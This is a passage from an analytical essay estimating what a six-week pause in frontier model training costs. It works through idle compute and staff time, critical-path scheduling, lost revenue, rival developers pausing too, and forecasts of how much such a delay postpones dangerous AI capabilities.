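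Whether staff pay counts as a cost of a delay depends partly on whether the company would have moved the people anyway. In April, Anthropic would have. It explains that its security team started the effort because the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and researchers left pretraining and RL for security work without any announced stop in training. The pay of those 150 engineers is therefore a cost of better security. The November transfer is more closely tied to the delay, because both follow from the decision to hold the next model to a higher standard.

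Even then, only the time that transferred employees spend changing jobs is wasted. For 100 people who each lose 7.5 working days, that comes to about $3 million. Counting their full pay as a loss would be a mistake, because the figure would be the same whether they improved the company's security during the pause or did nothing.

Payroll figures don't include the transfers' other effects. If the transferred staff are still on security work in January, the teams that start the next run will be smaller, which could slow the run or its preparation. With fewer inference engineers, Anthropic may also find it harder to switch idle accelerators to serving paying customers, so redeployment would recover less of their cost.

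Transferring staff permanently is a separate decision from pausing a run and costs far more. A hundred people at $1 million a year cost $100 million annually, almost twelve times the cost of the staff time wasted in the six-week example. That sum belongs in an estimate of what Anthropic's whole safety effort costs, but not in the cost of a six-week pause.

### How a pause moves a release date

A six-week pause need not delay a model's release by six weeks, because developers work on many tasks at once. In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. A delay to any task on that path delays the finish by the same amount. Other tasks have slack, the time they can slip before they delay anything else.

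Suppose that a model has ten weeks of pretraining left, while the engineers who build its RL environments need another 14 weeks. RL will then take eight weeks, and final testing four. RL can begin only when both the pretrained model and the environments are ready, so the release is

max(10, 14) + 8 + 4 = 26 weeks away

The environments are on the critical path, and pretraining has four weeks of slack. The developer now pauses pretraining for six weeks:

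| What happens | RL starts | Release | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Week 14 | Week 26 | None |
| Only pretraining stops | Week 16 | Week 28 | 2 weeks |
| Only pretraining stops, and staff prepare tests that halve the final testing | Week 16 | Week 26 | None |
| Work on the environments stops too | Week 20 | Week 32 | 6 weeks |
| Only pretraining stops, but RL misses part of its cluster slot | Week 16 | Week 38 | 12 weeks |

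The last row assumes that the developer had reserved a cluster for RL from week 14 to week 22 and promised it to another team for the following ten weeks. RL now starts two weeks late and runs for six weeks, and its last two weeks of work have to wait until week 32. The developer could instead let RL finish first, but that would delay the other team's model by two weeks. A company with spare machines could avoid both delays, though the leading developers have few.

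In this example, a pause in RL delays the whole schedule by the full length of the pause, because the finished model can't be tested until RL ends. OpenAI's two-week RL pause in the summer may therefore have delayed its models by close to two weeks. The company could have recovered some of that time by testing unfinished versions during the pause.

A developer has more chances to catch up after a delayed start. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, a 117-day run that started six weeks late would need only about 103 days, so the developer would recover two of the six weeks. If methods are improving twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, or ninefold a year, it would recover nearly four. Both figures assume that research on training methods continues during the delay and that the developer uses the whole gain to finish sooner.

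Anthropic has kept that research going. In a footnote to his November essay, which Rojas quotes, Amodei wrote that smaller-scale research and development "will allow us to make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Recovering two weeks out of six would fit that description.

The developer can also recover time by using more chips. To finish a 117-day run in 75 days, it would need 56% more, or about 312,000 H100s instead of 200,000. If training stayed equally efficient, the run would use the same number of chip-hours and cost about the same. But larger clusters are usually somewhat less efficient, and the developer would have to take the extra machines from other work.

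Finally, something other than training may set the release date. Rojas reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, improve. If that restriction were still in force when the next model was ready, the six weeks lost at the start would not delay its general release. The restriction seems unlikely to last that long for a model that will take months to train, but it would matter for one that was nearly finished.

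### Delays without a pause

Developers also miss release dates for ordinary reasons, sometimes by more than six weeks. Meta planned to launch an API for its Muse Spark model alongside the model in April 2026. The API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, is the only way for developers to access Muse Spark.

Meta moved its API launch to May and then to June because testing exposed bugs and the company needed to build more infrastructure, according to 鲍 in *再度推迟发布，Meta继续在“AI泥潭”挣扎*, an article from the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. On June 2 there was still no launch date, according to Reuters' *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says* (2026). That was nearly two months after Meta's chief AI officer publicly promised that the API was coming soon. A Meta spokesperson replied the next day that the company was testing the API with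 partners and planned to release it within the month.

Meta had already finished training Muse Spark, so the delay came entirely from later work. If a developer's API is going to be two months late anyway, a six-week pause in training may not change the date customers can use the model. An outsider who saw only that date could not tell how much of the delay the pause caused.

Poor performance can delay a model too. 鲍 reports that Meta postponed an earlier model, Behemoth, in 2025 because its engineers could not improve it enough, and never formally released it. Software faults during training usually cause shorter delays. A bug made Hugging Face restart SmolLM3 about a tenth of the way through training, and a restart at the same point would set a 117-day run back about 11 days.

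Meta's record is weak evidence of how common long delays are, because it covers one company and the reports of the API delay rely on unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal. But it shows that a very well-funded developer can fall two months behind schedule without anyone ordering a pause.

### What a later release costs

Delaying a model delays its revenue, and some of that revenue may never come. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. In the 100,000-accelerator example, a six-week pause wastes $40 million after redeployment, or a little under $1 million a day. A new model that raised Anthropic's revenue by about 1% would bring in roughly the same amount each day. If it raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost nearly $380 million in sales, before subtracting the cost of serving the extra customers.

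This comparison suggests that slippage can easily cost more than idle machines. Three things could make the loss smaller:

- Anthropic is short of compute, so a better model could not bring in many more customers straight away. The extra revenue would have to come mainly from higher prices or from models that are cheaper to run.
- Anthropic has other new products to sell. Rojas notes that it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9.
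- If the successor to the delayed model slips as well, the delayed model will stay on sale for longer, and the company will recover some of the lost sales at the end.

The loss would be larger if customers left. Companies that build products on Claude plan around its releases, and Rojas suggests that a slower schedule could help rivals such as OpenAI and Google. A customer that rewrites its software for a rival's model may not return when the delayed Claude model is released. That risk depends on how far ahead the rivals are, so the loss from the same delay could vary widely between companies.

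### Six weeks or three days

The two best-known assessments of Anthropic's delay are far apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial". Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which his group thinks is slightly too low.

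Amodei compared the delay with the few months that separate American companies and with their lead over Chinese models, which is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but 12–23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company's example on safety influences competitors more when the company is ahead. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission, but he gives no figures.

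CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, interprets Anthropic's strategy as racing to build the most capable AI it can control and then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 thinks this strategy is deeply flawed and expects the lead to be less than a month when the time comes to pause. If so, a six-week delay would be longer than the entire lead. This is one critic's forecast, but it shows why a company in a close race might regard six weeks as a lot.

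The AI Futures Project instead estimates the date on which AI systems become dangerous. Its model simulates how AI speeds up research on better AI, and in this case it assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Two or three days is only 5–7% of the 42-day delay. Two features of AI development probably explain most of the difference.

A developer can keep improving its existing models while a pretraining run is delayed. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss a longer-lasting limit on pretraining, proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist. They think it plausible that RL and other later training could turn one of today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then help build still more capable systems. If they are right, a late pretraining run would hardly affect when that happens.

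Better methods also accumulate during a delay, and the company can apply them all at once when the run begins. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. They warn that it allows very quick catch-up growth when a limit ends, and that other developers could steal it in the meantime. They still favour such limits because the extra time may be worth the faster progress that follows.

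The estimated delay looks especially small compared with the group's estimate for a different measure. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Lifland predicts that if the company kept to this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

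Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effects of a waiting period add up because it applies to every new model, whereas the six-week delay happens once. Gould and Bostock still consider these gains modest, because researchers can keep using the best model already approved for that use, which is only slightly behind.

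These forecasts all depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI can improve itself, and Lifland stresses that his figures for a longer waiting period are medians of wide distributions. The pretraining delay forecast depends most on the assumption that progress does not rely heavily on better pretrained models. Larsen and colleagues say it is unclear how far later training can go without them. If later training soon hits a limit, dangerous capabilities will not arrive until the next large run, and the effect of the delay will be closer to weeks than days.

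Both assessments can therefore be right. Anthropic can lose much of a small lead to a delay that has almost no effect on when dangerous AI arrives, especially if its competitors are advancing at full speed. The delay to the next Claude model probably falls between the two estimates. At the threefold improvement rate used above, the model would appear about four weeks late.

### When rivals pause too

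Losing ground depends on what rivals do. Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its own next flagship model, according to Deutscher. Roughly,

ground lost to a rival = own slippage − rival's slippage

Suppose Anthropic's next model slips by four weeks and OpenAI's by three. Anthropic then loses one week to OpenAI. If Google stays on schedule, it gains four weeks on Anthropic and three on OpenAI. The first company to pause therefore takes the largest competitive risk, and each rival that also pauses reduces that risk.

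If every American frontier company slipped by four weeks, none would lose ground to the others, but all would lose four weeks to Chinese developers, or 8% to 15% of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Customers would have less reason to switch, since no American company would have a newer model to offer, but each company would still receive the revenue from its next model later than planned.

The direct costs do not cancel in this way. If two companies each leave 100,000 accelerators partly idle for six weeks, each wastes about $40 million, as in the earlier example, plus the cost of staff time.
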